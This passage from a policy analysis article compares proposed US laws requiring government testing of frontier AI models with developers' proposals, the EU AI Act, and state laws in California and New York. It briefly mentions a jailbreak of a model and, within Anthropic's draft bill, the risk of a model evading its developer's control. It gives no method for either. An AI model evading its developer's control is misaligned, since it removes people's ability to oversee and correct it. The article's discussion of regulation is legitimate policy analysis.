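Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would make direct government testing compulsory. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would deal with the gap that the summer's breaches exposed. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also mentions civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

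The MONITOR Act is stricter about release because a developer would have to wait for approval instead of waiting to see whether anyone objected. Hashim and colleagues say it in effect formalizes what the administration already does. That seems right for Fable 5, although the administration has no published procedure for developers to apply for approval.

The other two bills rely on private verifiers. If a developer chooses and pays its verifier, the verifier has a reason to be lenient, which is not a problem under the CAISI agreements. Gabriel Weil, whose argument the Center for AI Safety summarizes, suggests compulsory insurance instead. An insurer would lose its own money by overlooking a danger. The nuclear operators' institute benefits from a similar link to insurance, because a plant's grade affects its owner's premiums.

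Any of these laws would end free riding by large American developers such as Meta. Foreign developers are harder to reach. An American regulator could fine or block a company with American customers, but it could do little to one that only publishes model weights from abroad. In July the White House was reportedly considering a ban on open-weight Chinese models. A ban might keep these models out of American businesses, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading one.

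Thresholds based on computing power could also leave gaps. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below a threshold that Congress set a few years earlier. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models depends on measured cyber capability. This makes more sense, but someone has to test a model before deciding whether the law applies to it.

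Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is timing, because most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, compulsory testing would probably begin in September 2028. Until then, the government would rely on its emergency powers and whatever access developers chose to give.

### Will Congress pass one of them?

Democrats won the November midterm elections and will take control of Congress in January 2027. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in a headline that the results favored candidates who backed AI regulation. All three main bills have Democratic sponsors, so committees are more likely to consider them.

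Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. President Trump can veto anything that passes, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Only one Republican has signed on to any of the three bills, so they are far from that level of support. The administration could decide to support a law, perhaps to give the powers it used in June a firmer legal basis, but it would more likely want one that also limited the states.

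Elections may also deter legislators from taking up the subject. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, lost a Democratic congressional primary in June after campaign groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the race. Other politicians will have noticed how much money the issue attracted, although one defeat in a New York primary is weak evidence of national opinion.

### What developers want

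The large developers are no longer united against regulation, and the main dispute is over what a law should allow the government to do. When the government lifted its controls on 30 June, Anthropic asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". Anthropic had already said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

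Anthropic's private proposal was more cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress, which Politico obtained in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

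Anthropic says the Fable 5 jailbreak exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other models could also find. If so, the jailbreak would have fallen far short of that standard, and the draft would have protected the company from a repeat of June, unless the government could use export controls again.

Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's bill would arguably have made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after similar complaints from other safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

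In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Under his plan, a developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit.

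Anthropic would probably benefit from a law requiring these tests, because it already pays for much of this testing and the law would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. Compulsory screening would help the DNA suppliers that already screen in the same way. But a rule can benefit a company and also make the public safer. A better test of Sacks' charge is whether the rule would burden small developers without reducing much risk, which depends on the threshold.

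Other critics object less to rules than to how they are now being made. Adam Thierer complained that companies and officials were settling a "de facto licensing regime" in private. Trahan, who wants binding rules, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Their remedies differ, but a published law with a right of appeal would address some of both complaints. It would also give developers a way to challenge an order like the one in June, which no voluntary agreement has done.

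### Laws that already bind developers that sign nothing

The European Union has gone furthest toward compulsory rules. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a developer's information is inadequate or a systemic risk needs investigating. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

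A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that signatories were invited to join a task force that would help shape how the code works. The bigger advantage of signing is probably predictability, because Meta still has to satisfy the Commission and must work out how to do so without the code.

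This is the same arrangement as the EU's code on disinformation, and it makes a holdout much less damaging. The Act also covers foreign developers that put models on the European market. But it does not make developers wait for a government test before every release, so thousands of people could download an open-weight model before the Commission finished investigating it. The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, so it has had little chance to show how often it will use them.

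Political pressure could also weaken the law. In July 2025 a Commission spokesperson said there was "no pause" in the AI Act's timetable. A year later the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a different category from general-purpose models.

| Place | Duties on a developer that has signed nothing | Compulsory government testing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
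| European Union | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce risks and report incidents | If the Commission has grounds, but not before every release | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California | Publish safety practices and report severe incidents | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | Publish safety practices and report serious incidents | None | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
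| United Kingdom | None aimed at frontier models | None | Bill promised in 2024 and still delayed |

California's law, SB 53, also protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break it, according to TechBriefly (2025). The governor had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits and prohibited the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53 is easier to comply with because it mostly requires developers to publish what they do. It could still support testing indirectly, since the state could seek penalties from a company that publishes a promise to let outsiders test its models and then breaks it.

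Britain has one of the two most important government evaluators, but UK AISI still depends on developers' consent. The government said in July 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but it has repeatedly put the bill off. The Trump administration reportedly asked American developers to stop sharing unreleased models with UK AISI, which shows how the institute could lose access without a law, although a British law would have forced those companies to defy one of the two governments.

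### The closest older case

The American agreements now look most like the screening of synthetic DNA orders. In both cases, the leading companies adopted a practice before any law required it, and some of them then supported a law that would bind their rivals. Congress has bills on both but has not passed them. Meanwhile, the government has used existing powers to compel part of each industry, through research funding for DNA and export controls for AI. Careful suppliers of DNA had been screening for about 17 years without a general federal law, so a pending bill is weak evidence that compulsory AI testing is close.

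AI developers have faced more pressure toward compulsory rules than the DNA companies did. The DNA companies had no public failure like the summer's breaches, and no leading supplier lost its main product for 18 days. Nuclear power had both a frightening accident and a regulator that could close a plant, and its voluntary institute became strict within a few years. But the nuclear regulator acted under a law with established procedures. The Commerce Department's power over AI models depends much more on who is in office, and a new administration could stop using it as quickly as this one started.

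The carmakers' agreement became law partly because everyone could see they would miss their 140-gram target. The testing agreements have no public target, so developers can't visibly miss one. The White House accord has public deadlines, but they mostly require companies to hire people, make plans and write internal standards. All six companies could meet these deadlines and then tell Congress that the voluntary approach was working, even if CAISI had seen none of their latest models.
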